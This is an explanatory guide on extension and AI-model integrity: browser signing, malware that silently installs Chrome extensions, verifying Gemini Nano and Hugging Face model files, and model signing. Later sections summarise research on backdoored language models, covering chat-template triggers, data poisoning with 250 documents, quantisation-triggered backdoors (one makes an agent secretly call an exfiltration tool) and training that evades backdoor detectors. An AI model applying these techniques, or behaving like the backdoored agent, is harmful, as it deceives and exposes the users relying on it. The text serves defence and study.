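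Developers can load an unsigned extension for testing, but standard Firefox removes it when the browser closes. A program that tries to add an unsigned extension permanently by editing Firefox's settings should therefore fail, unless it can also alter the browser. Mozilla's Developer Edition, its Nightly test version and the extended-support version for organisations let users turn off the signature requirement.

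Mozilla may sign an extension after automated checks alone, so its signature doesn't show that a person has read the code. Relying on one signer also means one mistake can affect every user. In May 2019 a Mozilla signing certificate expired, and Firefox disabled extensions for users around the world until Mozilla released a fix.

### Installing an extension without the store's signature

Chrome doesn't always require the store proof, which is Google's signature on an extension package. Chromium's *crx_verifier.h* (2017) defines one package check that requires it and another that accepts any correctly signed CRX3 file. Aleksic (2022) found in *Chromium Deep Dive* that the browser requires Google's signature for extensions from the store but not for those that a company installs by policy.

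Companies need this exception for internal tools they don't want to publish. The company signs the package with its own key, so Chrome can still detect changes and recognise later versions, but Google may never have seen the code. Chrome is designed to accept such policies only from an administrator. On Linux, for example, it checks whether ordinary users could have edited the policy file, but malware with administrator rights can pass that check.

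Chrome's developer mode lets a developer load a folder of files as an "unpacked" extension without the package check. Otherwise, developers would have to submit every small change to the store before trying it. But a folder has no header, signatures or signed list of hashes, so Chrome can't verify who wrote the files or whether someone has changed them.

Malware can make Chrome load such a folder without the user's involvement. Two examples came to light in September 2026. One, KREMLIN, steals passwords and login sessions. Despite its name, it has "nothing to do with Russia" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chrome and Edge browsers hijacked by KREMLIN malware*). Batista (2026), in *Malware brasileiro invade Chrome e Edge sem pedir permissão*, reports that it had infected 1,515 computers, almost all in Brazil.

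According to a machine-written DoNews brief, *新型恶意软件KREMLIN绕过Chrome/Edge安全机制强制安装扩展*, KREMLIN reached its victims in files disguised as bank documents and installed an extension named AVSync. DoNews also reports that Elastic Security Labs disrupted the campaign by taking control of a web address the malware depended on.

The second example, PEEP, poses as a bookmarks extension. The Hacker News' *PEEP Turns Chrome and Edge Into Post-Compromise Backdoors for Host Command Execution* (2026) describes how it lets an attacker steal logins and run commands on the victim's computer. Security Arsenal explains that the attacker must already be able to run programs on that computer, and that PEEP never passes through a store, so store review could not have caught it.

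Both exploit the way Chrome and Edge record which extensions are installed. The browser keeps this record in a settings file called Secure Preferences, with a keyed hash (a fingerprint that depends on a secret value) for each protected setting. When the browser starts, it recalculates the hashes to detect outside changes. But because the browser must calculate them itself, the information it needs is on the same computer, where malware can also find it. *Software Extensions*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, lists this kind of silent installation. Picazo-Sanchez, Schneider and Sabelfeld had already shown in *HMAC and “Secure Preferences”* that the protection could be defeated.

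Newer versions of Chrome add a second hash with a better-protected key, but the browser can still fall back on the older check. Gomez (2026), in *Attack of The Extensions*, used this fallback to build a tool that installs extensions silently. Gomez works for SpecterOps, a company that tests organisations' defences by simulating attacks.

An extension is useful even to malware that already runs on a computer. Chrome on Windows now encrypts its cookies in a way that makes them much harder for other programs to read, but an extension can request them from the browser and receive them decrypted. The extension also restarts whenever the browser does. Removing it may not end the attack, because the malware can install it again. Someone who finds an unfamiliar unpacked extension should treat the whole computer as compromised.

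### Copying another extension's identity

A sideloaded extension can also take the identity of a legitimate one. Developers can put a public key in the manifest, under "key", so that an extension keeps the same identity while they test it in different folders. Chrome calculates the identity from this key. For an unpacked extension, it doesn't require a signature proving that the developer holds the private key.

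Public keys aren't secret, so anyone can copy the summariser's key into a malicious extension's manifest. Chrome then gives that extension the summariser's 32-letter ID. The attacker doesn't have to break the hash or steal a private key. This is how SquareX's researchers replaced one of Comet's built-in extensions.

Gomez points out that such a copy can pass a company's list of approved extensions if the list contains only identities. It may also get access that other software reserves for the real extension. For instance, a copy of a password manager could try to request passwords from the manager's desktop program through native messaging.

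Software that relies on an extension's identity also needs to know how the extension was installed. Chrome records whether each extension came from the store, company policy or a local folder (an "unpacked" extension). An unpacked extension with the identity of a well-known store product deserves immediate investigation, unless the computer belongs to one of the product's developers.

### What a valid signature proves

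When Chrome installs version 5.1 from the store, the signatures prove that Google released exactly these files under the summariser's identity, so the user can be confident that nobody changed the package on the way, even on an untrusted network. The signed list also protects the files on disk from changes.

The signatures don't show who uploaded the version or whether the code is safe. Google signs what its review approves, so any malicious code the reviewers miss gets a valid signature. Some extensions, such as Clean Master, also download content later, which the signatures can't cover.

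An extension's signature stays valid after Google removes the extension from its store. The copy of ModHeader that Google removed in July would still pass every signature check. To stop an extension that is already installed, Google has to tell each browser separately to disable it.

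## Checking the models that browsers and extensions download

Chrome delivers its language model, Gemini Nano, in the same signed package format it uses for extensions. Chrome checks the package before unpacking it, but there is little public evidence that it checks the model's files again afterwards. The browser does not run this check on a model that an extension downloads itself, so the extension's developer has to build one.

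### How Gemini Nano reaches the computer

According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a small test program on the graphics processor (GPU) when a page or extension first requests a session with one of the browser's built-in AI functions. Depending on the result, Chrome downloads a model with about four billion weights or one with about two billion. Slower machines may get a version for the main processor (CPU), and machines below Google's minimum requirements get no model.

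*You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a technical post published with Chrome 148 in May 2026, describes the steps in more detail.

1. Chrome assigns the machine to a performance class. It chooses the CPU version if, for example, the GPU has less than 3,000 MiB of memory or produces fewer than five tokens (pieces of words) a second.
2. Chrome asks Google's update server for the model, which is a component, meaning a part of the browser that Google updates separately. The request says which versions the machine can run.
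3. The server replies with a list of download addresses, and Chrome fetches the package into a temporary folder.
4. Chrome checks the package's signatures and unpacks it into a folder named "OptGuideOnDeviceModel", with a subfolder for the version.

Most of the package is a single file, "weights.bin". In May it was 4,269,932,544 bytes in the GPU version and 2,862,920,655 bytes in the CPU version.

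The component updater in Chromium (2014) accepts only packages signed by Google. The unpacker in Chromium (2022) also requires a signature from the component's own key, so an attacker can't substitute a genuine Google package meant for another purpose.

These signatures are essential because part of the delivery uses unencrypted HTTP. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, Alexander Hanff reports that his logs contained an HTTP address for a small control file that specifies where Chrome gets the weights.

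### A hash tree for a four-gigabyte file

To check part of a large file against an ordinary hash, a program has to read the whole file. With a hash tree, which the investigators used on ModHeader's script, it doesn't. The model's package includes a signed list in the same format. Chromium's *verified_contents.cc* (2014) documents a block size of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 hashes, the group size in Chromium's *content_hash_reader.cc* (2014).

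For the GPU version of the weights, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Divide the file into blocks. 4,269,932,544 ÷ 4,096 is exactly 1,042,464, so there are 1,042,464 blocks. The hashes of these blocks are the leaves of the tree.
2. Join the leaves in groups of 128 and hash each group. 1,042,464 ÷ 128 is 8,144.25, which makes 8,145 groups, with only 32 hashes in the last one.
3. Group the 8,145 new hashes in the same way, which produces 64 hashes.
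4. Hash those 64 together to get a single hash, the root.

| Level | Number of hashes | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1,042,464 | 33,358,848 bytes |
| Second level | 8,145 | 260,640 bytes |
| Third level | 64 | 2,048 bytes |
| Root | 1 | 32 bytes |

The tree-building code in Chromium (2014) repeats the grouping until one hash, the root, remains. Google needs to sign only the root of each file's tree. If someone changes one byte of the weights, the hash of that byte's block changes, along with one hash at every level above it, including the root.

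A program can store the 33 megabytes of leaves and check them against the signed root. It can then check any block by hashing just that block and comparing the result with the block's leaf. Chrome does this for extension files.

### Does Chrome check the weights again when it loads them?

Chromium's unpacker checks the signatures on the whole package, unpacks the files and makes sure the signed list is saved beside them. It doesn't compare the files with the list, although *You can finally use the new Prompt API* says that Chrome's component updater uses the list to verify the installation.

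The component installer in Chromium (2014) runs each component's own verification function after installation and again when the browser starts. That function may hash every file or only confirm that the files exist, and the installer adds no hash check of its own. The program that loads the model is closed source, so outsiders can't rule out a hash check there.

The Chromium change *Load a CPU on-device model from a file path from on-device-internals* lets a diagnostic page in Chrome load a model from a chosen place on the disk, which suggests that the loader can run a file that didn't come from a signed package. Normal use may be stricter, but it is safest to assume that Chrome checks the weights only at installation.

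An administrator can test this on a spare computer by closing Chrome, changing a few bytes in the middle of "weights.bin" and restarting the browser. If the model still works, Chrome didn't check the whole file. For routine checks, the administrator can compare the file's hash with the hash on other machines that have the same model version and the same GPU or CPU build. A mismatch would show that one of the files had changed.

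Only a program that can already write to the user's files could alter Gemini Nano's weights, and such a program would have easier ways to steal passwords. But Chrome uses the model to detect scams, so altered weights could keep Chrome from flagging the attacker's pages. The change would last until Chrome next replaced the model.

### Updates and add-on weights

Google says that Chrome checks for a new model each time the browser starts. If there is one, Chrome downloads the whole file, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would be slow. Chrome keeps using the old model during the download, then switches to the new one without a restart.

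Some functions, such as the Proofreader API, also need add-on weights made with Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA). A model stores many of its weights in large tables. LoRA leaves each table unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048, which has about 4.2 million weights, a typical LoRA might use tables of 2,048 by 16 and 16 by 2,048, which have 65,536 weights in total.

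Chrome downloads add-on weights only for the functions that need them, and checks for new ones every day. It can replace them without changing the main model, but a new main model always needs new add-on weights. A matching hash for "weights.bin" therefore isn't enough to show that two computers will give the same answers. An administrator also has to compare the add-on weights and the configuration file.

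### What pages and extensions can find out about the model

A user can see the model's version on Chrome's diagnostic page, chrome://on-device-internals, but a web page or extension can't query it from JavaScript. *You can finally use the new Prompt API* reports that Mozilla objects to this in its case against the API. Developers who don't know which model is running can't work around its particular faults. They can prompt the model for its name, but in the post's example it returned "Gemini 1.0" twice and "Gemini 1.0 Pro" once, while the diagnostic page listed it as "v3Nano".

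Mozilla also worries that developers will write prompts that suit only Google's model, and that Google's usage policy doesn't make clear who is responsible for misuse. CyberInsider reports that Mozilla's Jake Archibald warned of "severe negative consequences" for interoperability.

The developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, share Mozilla's concerns. They add that pages can use the model without asking the user, which drains the battery, and can use the API to help identify a device. The developers also consider it misleading to call local processing "more private", because the page writes the prompt and can send the answer anywhere.

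That last objection is correct. A local model keeps the text away from a cloud AI provider, but it doesn't protect the text from the site or extension that sends the prompt.

Once Chrome has the model, any page with access to the API can send one prompt after another without further consent. According to the post, Chrome gives visible tabs priority and temporarily disables the API if it crashes three times, but Chrome's public code sets no limit on the number of prompts. Extensions' background workers can also use the API, though ordinary web workers can't.

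The missing version number is also a security problem, because an extension would have no direct way to refuse a faulty model released by Google. A developer whose extension sorts spam could run a few test messages through the model at the start of each session and turn the feature off if the answers are wrong. This would catch a badly broken model, but not one that fails only on inputs the developer didn't test.

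### The dispute over silent downloads

Hanff, who had objected to Claude Desktop's native messaging files in April, turned to Gemini Nano in May 2026. On 23 April he had created a Chrome profile for automated privacy tests of 100 websites, and nobody typed or clicked anything in it. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome created Gemini Nano's folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April and finished installing the model 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.

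This differs from the usual trigger that Google describes, in which a page calls a function to start a session. But Google also documents that calling another function to check whether the model is available can start the download if the profile is new and scam detection is active.

Hanff's day-old profile was visiting other people's websites, so one of them could have made that call. He also found an active setting named "OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload", which suggests that Chrome can start the download itself. Either way, the model arrived without the user asking for it.

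Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* partly confirmed the finding. The reporter found the file on one Mac but not on another or on a colleague's laptop. On a personal laptop, the file appeared shortly after an update to Chrome 148.

Accounts also differ on whether Chrome downloads the model again after deletion. Google's page on model management says that Chrome does not automatically download the model again after removing it, but Google's page on the Prompt API says that it does once the computer meets the requirements again. Engadget's reporter deleted the folder by hand, and the file returned within minutes. Android Authority reports Google's warning that deleting the files by hand doesn't prevent future downloads.

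Google began adding an "On-device AI" switch to the "System" page of Chrome's settings in February. Turning it off removes the model and prevents further downloads. Android Authority reported in May that some users still didn't have the switch. Hanff was right only about those users in saying that home users could stop the downloads only through Chrome's experimental settings or by uninstalling the browser.

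Hanff argues, as he did about Claude Desktop, that the download breaches Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which waives consent only if the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. He says Chrome works without the file. Google told Engadget that the model provides "important security capabilities like scam detection". Scam detection is a reason to offer the model, but it doesn't show that a browser strictly needs it.

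Hanff also estimates that delivering the model once to each device caused between 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of carbon emissions. The range depends on his assumption that between 100 million and one billion devices received it, since Google doesn't publish the number.

The dispute is about whether users agreed to the download, which a valid signature doesn't show. None of this suggests that anyone tampered with the file. Hanff also points out that Chrome may not process a query locally even when the model is installed. The prominent "AI Mode" button in the address bar sends queries to Google's servers instead of using the local model.

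### Turning the local model off

An administrator can block the model with the Chrome policy "GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings". Setting it to 1 prevents the download, and Google says that Chrome deletes an existing model if a policy disables the feature. Chrome's more general policy for stopping component updates is a poor substitute, because Chromium's code exempts some components from it and it can also stop updates unrelated to AI.

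Chrome may delete the model for lack of disk space, or if the user hasn't met certain criteria, such as using the API, for 30 days. Any deletion can happen in the middle of a session. An extension that promises local processing should report that the model is unavailable rather than silently send the user's text to a cloud service.

### Edge and Firefox

Microsoft Edge offers the Prompt API with a different model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. Microsoft has published the model's weights, so researchers can study them, whereas Google hasn't published Gemini Nano's. The programs that run the models in Edge and Chrome are both closed source. A researcher could compare the hash of Edge's model file with that of the published weights, but the hashes would match only if Microsoft had left the file format unchanged.

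In August, *Chrome may use an extra 20 gigabytes of storage on your devices* (Brinkmann, 2026) reported that Google and Microsoft had both increased the storage requirements for local AI. The title could mislead readers about Chrome, because Google told Android Authority that its models still take up about 4 gigabytes and that Chrome downloads them only if about 20 gigabytes are free.

Firefox doesn't support the Prompt API, though Mozilla has been testing a separate interface that lets extensions run local models. For Firefox's own features, such as tab groups or descriptions of images in PDFs, Mozilla has sketched functions that install and remove each feature's models. A comment in the code says to install a model when the user explicitly enables the feature. The installation functions are still placeholders that only write a log entry, so they show only what Mozilla intends. The plan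 resembles one of Hanff's suggestions, that Chrome download the model only when someone first uses a feature that needs it.

### When an extension brings its own model

An extension can also run a model its developer chose. Two common libraries for this are Transformers.js, which runs models in the ONNX format, and WebLLM, which runs language models on the GPU. Both can download models from Hugging Face, a website where people publish them.

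Suppose the page summariser from earlier replaces its cloud service with a small model from Hugging Face. The developer could put the model in the extension's package, where the store's signature would cover it, but users might have to download it again with each update. If the extension fetches the model separately, the developer can include a list like this one in the package. The identifier and hashes are shortened here.

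```json
{
  "repository": "example-org/page-summary",
  "revision": "3f9c1b7e...",
  "files": {
    "config.json": "a41c06d9...",
    "generation_config.json": "5d20b8f3...",
    "tokenizer.json": "77e0c5a2...",
    "tokenizer_config.json": "0b5d91ee...",
    "chat_template.jinja": "c2f84a17...",
    "onnx/model_q4.onnx": "91da3f60..."
  }
}
```

The store signs the package that contains the list of hashes, so an attacker who takes over the model's Hugging Face page can't change the hashes to match an altered model. The extension then uses the list in five steps.

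1. **Request one exact revision.** By default, both libraries follow the "main" branch, which the model's owner can change at any time. The developer should give the full identifier of one commit (a saved state of all the files). A version tag is less reliable because the owner can move it.
2. **Check each file before the library reads it.** The extension calculates the file's hash and compares it with the list. It should reject any file that isn't listed, including extra files the library requests.
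3. **Pass on the bytes it has checked.** If the extension checks a file and then downloads it again for the library, the second copy may be different.
4. **Check the cached copy each time it loads the model.** The libraries store downloaded files in the browser, where another program or a faulty update could change them.
5. **Refuse to run if a check fails.** The extension can delete the file and try the same revision once more. If that also fails, it should turn the feature off and tell the user. Falling back to the latest version would let an attacker get around the check by causing an error.

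The central check takes only a few lines of code.

```js
async function checkFile(name, response) {
  const bytes = await response.arrayBuffer();
  const digest = await crypto.subtle.digest("SHA-256", bytes);
  const hex = [...new Uint8Array(digest)]
    .map(b => b.toString(16).padStart(2, "0"))
    .join("");
  if (hex !== PINNED.files[name]) {
    throw new Error("Rejected model file: " + name);
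  }
  return bytes;
}
```

Transformers.js lets a developer replace its cache with their own, so the extension can run this check whenever the library looks up a file. The browser's hash function needs the whole file in memory, which is impractical for a file of several gigabytes. A developer can split large weights into smaller files, as WebLLM's format already does, or use a library that hashes a file piece by piece.

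The extension should run the model in its own page or background worker. If a content script stores the model in the browser's cache, the files go into the storage of the website it runs on, where the site's scripts could replace them.

### Why the small files matter

The weights and the other files in a model download all determine what the model does. A developer might check only the weights because they make up almost all of the download.

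The configuration of a model that sorts web pages may state that output 0 means "safe" and output 1 means "phishing". An attacker who swaps these labels reverses every result without changing the weights. An attacker can also turn one word into another by changing an entry in the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model takes as input.

A chat template arranges the system's instructions and the user's messages into the model's input format. It is a small program with conditions and loops, so an attacker could make it add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that mention a bank.

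### Model files that can run code

Some model formats contain only numbers and descriptions, while others can run code as soon as a program opens them.

| Format | Can opening the file run code? | Where an extension developer may encounter it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files based on pickle, often ending in .pt, .pth or .bin | Yes, unless the program restricts what it loads | Before converting a model for the browser |
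| Keras files with Lambda layers | Yes, if the program allows them | Before converting a model for the browser |
| WebAssembly (.wasm) | Yes, because it is a program | In both WebLLM and Transformers.js |
| Safetensors | No, it holds numbers with their names and dimensions | Before converting a model for the browser |
| ONNX | Not by itself, though it lists operations for the program to carry out | In Transformers.js |
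| GGUF | Not by itself, though it may contain a chat template | In desktop programs that an extension uses |

The ending of a file name does not reliably indicate whether the file uses pickle. Many ".bin" files from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use it, but WebLLM's ".bin" files contain only weights.

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include calling a function that runs a command on the computer. An extension written in JavaScript doesn't open such files, but its developer might open one when converting a model to ONNX. A command in a malicious file could then steal the credentials used to publish the extension.

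Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default loaded only weights and a few simple types of data. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file bypass it. It is safer to start from a Safetensors file and convert it on a machine without credentials.

WebLLM needs a WebAssembly file compiled for the model, and Transformers.js uses WebAssembly to run its calculations. Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code covers WebAssembly as well as JavaScript, so the developer has to include these files in the extension's package. Transformers.js may fetch its WebAssembly files from a public server by default, and the developer has to change that setting.

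### Flaws in the programs that read models

A model file that holds only data can still be dangerous if the program that reads it has a flaw. CVE-2024-23496 affected llama.cpp, a popular program for running GGUF models. A GGUF file states the length of each piece of text it contains, and llama.cpp added one to that length before reserving memory for the text. If an attacker entered the largest possible number, the sum wrapped round to zero. The program then reserved almost no space, and the text it copied in overwrote adjacent memory, which could let the attacker run code.

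Chat templates caused a similar problem in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. The package ran the templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious template could run commands on the computer (CVE-2024-34359).

The damage depends on where the flawed program runs. WebAssembly confines a program to its own area of memory, so a similar flaw in an extension's model library would probably not give an attacker control of the whole computer, though the attacker might still control the model's answers. A desktop program that an extension reaches through native messaging runs with the user's full permissions, so a flaw there could expose all the user's files.

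The extension should check a file's hash before any other code reads it, so that a substituted file never reaches the flawed program. Like a lockfile, the list of hashes doesn't help against a file that was already malicious when the developer added it, so the developer also has to keep the library up to date and run it with as few permissions as possible.

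## Tracing a model's origin and testing for tampered weights

The list of hashes in the page summariser's package ensures that every user runs the model files its developer chose, but it doesn't show who made those files or how. The developer also needs a signature that identifies the model's publisher and a record of how the publisher made the model.

### Signing a whole model

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also publishes SLSA, released a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover all of a model's files, including the configuration and tokenizer. A publisher can sign with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the process has five steps.

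1. The signing tool calculates the hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which has nothing to do with an extension's manifest.
3. The publisher signs in to an account, for example with Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes. The tool signs the manifest with this key.
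4. The tool records the signature in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Publishers can also search the log for signatures that someone else made in their name.
5. The recipient's tool checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares the signer's identity with the one the recipient expects.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest and its signature go into a single file beside the model, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

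The last step depends on the recipient knowing who should have signed the model. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model enters the signer's identity and the service that verifies it. The developer should get both from the publisher's own website, because an impostor's model page would list the impostor's account.

Suppose the organisation that developed the summariser's model has signed the model's folder. An attacker then copies the folder, changes the chat template and uploads the result to another Hugging Face page.

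| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | a41c06d9... | a41c06d9... |
| generation_config.json | 5d20b8f3... | 5d20b8f3... |
| tokenizer.json | 77e0c5a2... | 77e0c5a2... |
| tokenizer_config.json | 0b5d91ee... | 0b5d91ee... |
| chat_template.jinja | c2f84a17... | **e6093bd1...** |
| onnx/model_q4.onnx | 91da3f60... | 91da3f60... |

The check fails because of the template, even though the weights are genuine. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature no longer matches. If they sign the altered manifest from their own account, the signer's identity is wrong. They could also delete the signature file, so the developer has to reject unsigned copies of a model that its publisher normally signs.

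Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates in GGUF model files without changing the weights. The new lines gave the model hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. The researchers measured no loss of accuracy when the phrase was absent. Hugging Face's automatic security scans did not flag the altered files.

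A signature on the weights alone would not have caught this attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the entire release because they treat templates and configuration files as code that people will keep editing. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs blocks the attack.

### Who signs models in 2026

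NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue using the OpenSSF format. But according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), software that downloads models to a server doesn't check these signatures unless an operator configures it to. Red Hat supplies a tool that checks them before a model starts on a company's servers. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, says Google's data-science site Kaggle is adopting it too.

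These efforts mostly serve companies that run models on their own servers. OpenSSF's tools run from the command line or in Python, so an extension can't easily use them in the browser. The summariser's developer can instead check the signature when choosing a new version of the model, then put the hashes of the checked files in the extension's package.

### Records of how a model was made

ralphbean, a contributor to the Sigstore project, distinguishes signatures from two other records that can accompany a model. One is a provenance record, for which publishers can use the SLSA format. The other is an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into the model, such as datasets, software and any earlier model it was based on.

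For the summariser's model, the bill of materials might list a general language model, two collections of news articles and the program that converted the finished model to ONNX. If researchers discover that someone tampered with one of the collections, the developer can see at once that the model is affected. Without it, the developer would have to ask the publisher, who might not answer.

But the publisher writes the list and could leave something out. Outsiders can rarely check it by retraining the model, because that costs too much and small differences between computers can change the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that no efficient method exists for cryptographically tying a record of the training data to the models trained on that data. The publisher can sign the bill of materials, but the signature only shows who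 made the claims in it.

### Where conversion breaks the chain

Developers usually release models with 16 or 32 bits per weight, which makes the files too large for most browsers. Someone therefore quantises the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, often four. This changes nearly every byte of the weights, so the developer's signature doesn't match the smaller file.

The person who quantised the model can sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one can sign a tampered file just as easily. They propose that a third party repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build.

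Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained model weights. For up to 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data. But none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, and only 19 gave the version of llama.cpp, the conversion program.

These details matter because processors round differently. Some calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The results differ very slightly, but this can change the scale the program uses for a block of weights and therefore the bytes it writes.

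Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce model files from four repositories by one publisher. They could not reproduce any of the four-bit files using only the information on the model pages. After they added the arithmetic setting and the publisher's choice of format for each table of weights, seven of the eight four-bit and eight-bit files matched exactly on an Intel-type processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration data, the statistics the program uses to determine which weights matter most. When they recalculated these from the same text, none of the 186 sets of values was identical to the publisher's.

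If untampered copies of a model differ, an attacker can hide changes among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million small edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could pass as ordinary variation. Random edits would probably do little harm, but Liu and Tsai also made targeted edits to the weights for a single word. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical tests did not detect the edits.

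A compiler setting that prevents the combined operation made the output identical on both types of processor Liu and Tsai tested, apart from one minor exception in an older version. The setting had almost no effect on the model's quality. llama.cpp did not use it by default, and they recommend that it should. They also want whoever converts a model to sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the hashes of the original weights and the calibration data.

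The study did not cover the ONNX and WebLLM formats that extensions use, but a maker's signature on the original weights can't verify files converted to those formats either. The summariser's developer can download the signed original and convert it themselves instead of relying on someone else's conversion.

### Abandoned model names

A developer can also get the wrong model by trusting its name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its owner and title, as in "DentalAI/toothfAIry", an invented example from Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025). Saraf and Balassiano found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old name and upload a different model under the same title.

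If the organisation has left Hugging Face without transferring its models, programs that use them stop working until the attacker's copies appear, which gives the programs' developers a chance to notice. A transfer is more dangerous because the programs keep working. Suppose a company buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new account. If an attacker then registers "DentalAI", the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

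Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each, they took over an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI.

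The researchers recommend requesting one exact revision of the model or keeping a private copy. An extension that requests an exact revision and checks hashes is safe from a silent replacement. The danger returns when the developer looks for an update, finds a newer version under the familiar name and calculates new hashes from it. The signer's identity is then the most useful check, because someone who registers an abandoned Hugging Face name doesn't gain the former owner's signing key or email account.

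### Poisoned training data

A model signed by its rightful publisher can still be harmful, because the publisher may have unknowingly trained it on data that an attacker had altered. Attackers usually poison training data in this way to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, a range that includes models the size of Gemini Nano. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random text.

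With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker could plausibly publish 250 web pages and wait for a company to collect them.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this number. One hundred documents were not enough. A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and one that makes an agent leak data might need many more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

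An attacker who can influence fine-tuning may have an easier task. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For extension developers, a small model that an unknown person has fine-tuned is therefore a greater worry than a well-known original.

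### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

An attacker who controls the training can also use quantisation as the trigger. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.1, so weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker first trains a model that misbehaves after rounding. They then retrain the full-size model to behave well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same stored value. The full-size model passes tests, but quantising it brings back the bad behaviour.

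Real formats are more complicated because they choose a separate scale for each block of weights, but *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents an attack on the GGUF formats. Liu and Tsai ran its code on a small model and did not get a working attack, though they call this attempt preliminary. Repeating the conversion would not expose such an attack, because whoever quantised the model did so honestly.

*AGENTQ* (2026) applies the idea to agents. In one test, the researchers asked a model to calculate the return on an investment, using the same prompt and tools each time. The full-size version made only the correct tool call in all ten runs. The four-bit version also made the correct call in every run, but each time it also called "DIAGNOSTIC_TRACE_SUBMIT", the tool the attackers had chosen to receive data.

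Test results for one quantised version of a model may not apply to another. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) found that whether an attack survives depends on the quantisation method and the model's design as well as the number of bits. Developers therefore have to test the exact file that users will run.

### What backdoor detectors can find

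Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three observations about models with backdoors. They tend to output parts of their poisoned training data when prompted with the markers from their chat template. A trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, scores fragments of it and produces a ranked list of possible triggers.

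Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the response varies, as when the trigger makes the model write insecure code. Backdoors triggered by a topic are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

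*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, then measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. Because any fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly, the method compares each score with scores from a few clean fine-tuned models. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

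Khilar also attacked the method by training models with a penalty on the pattern it checks for. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The main tests used a synthetic task and models with fewer than 400 million weights, much smaller than Gemini Nano.

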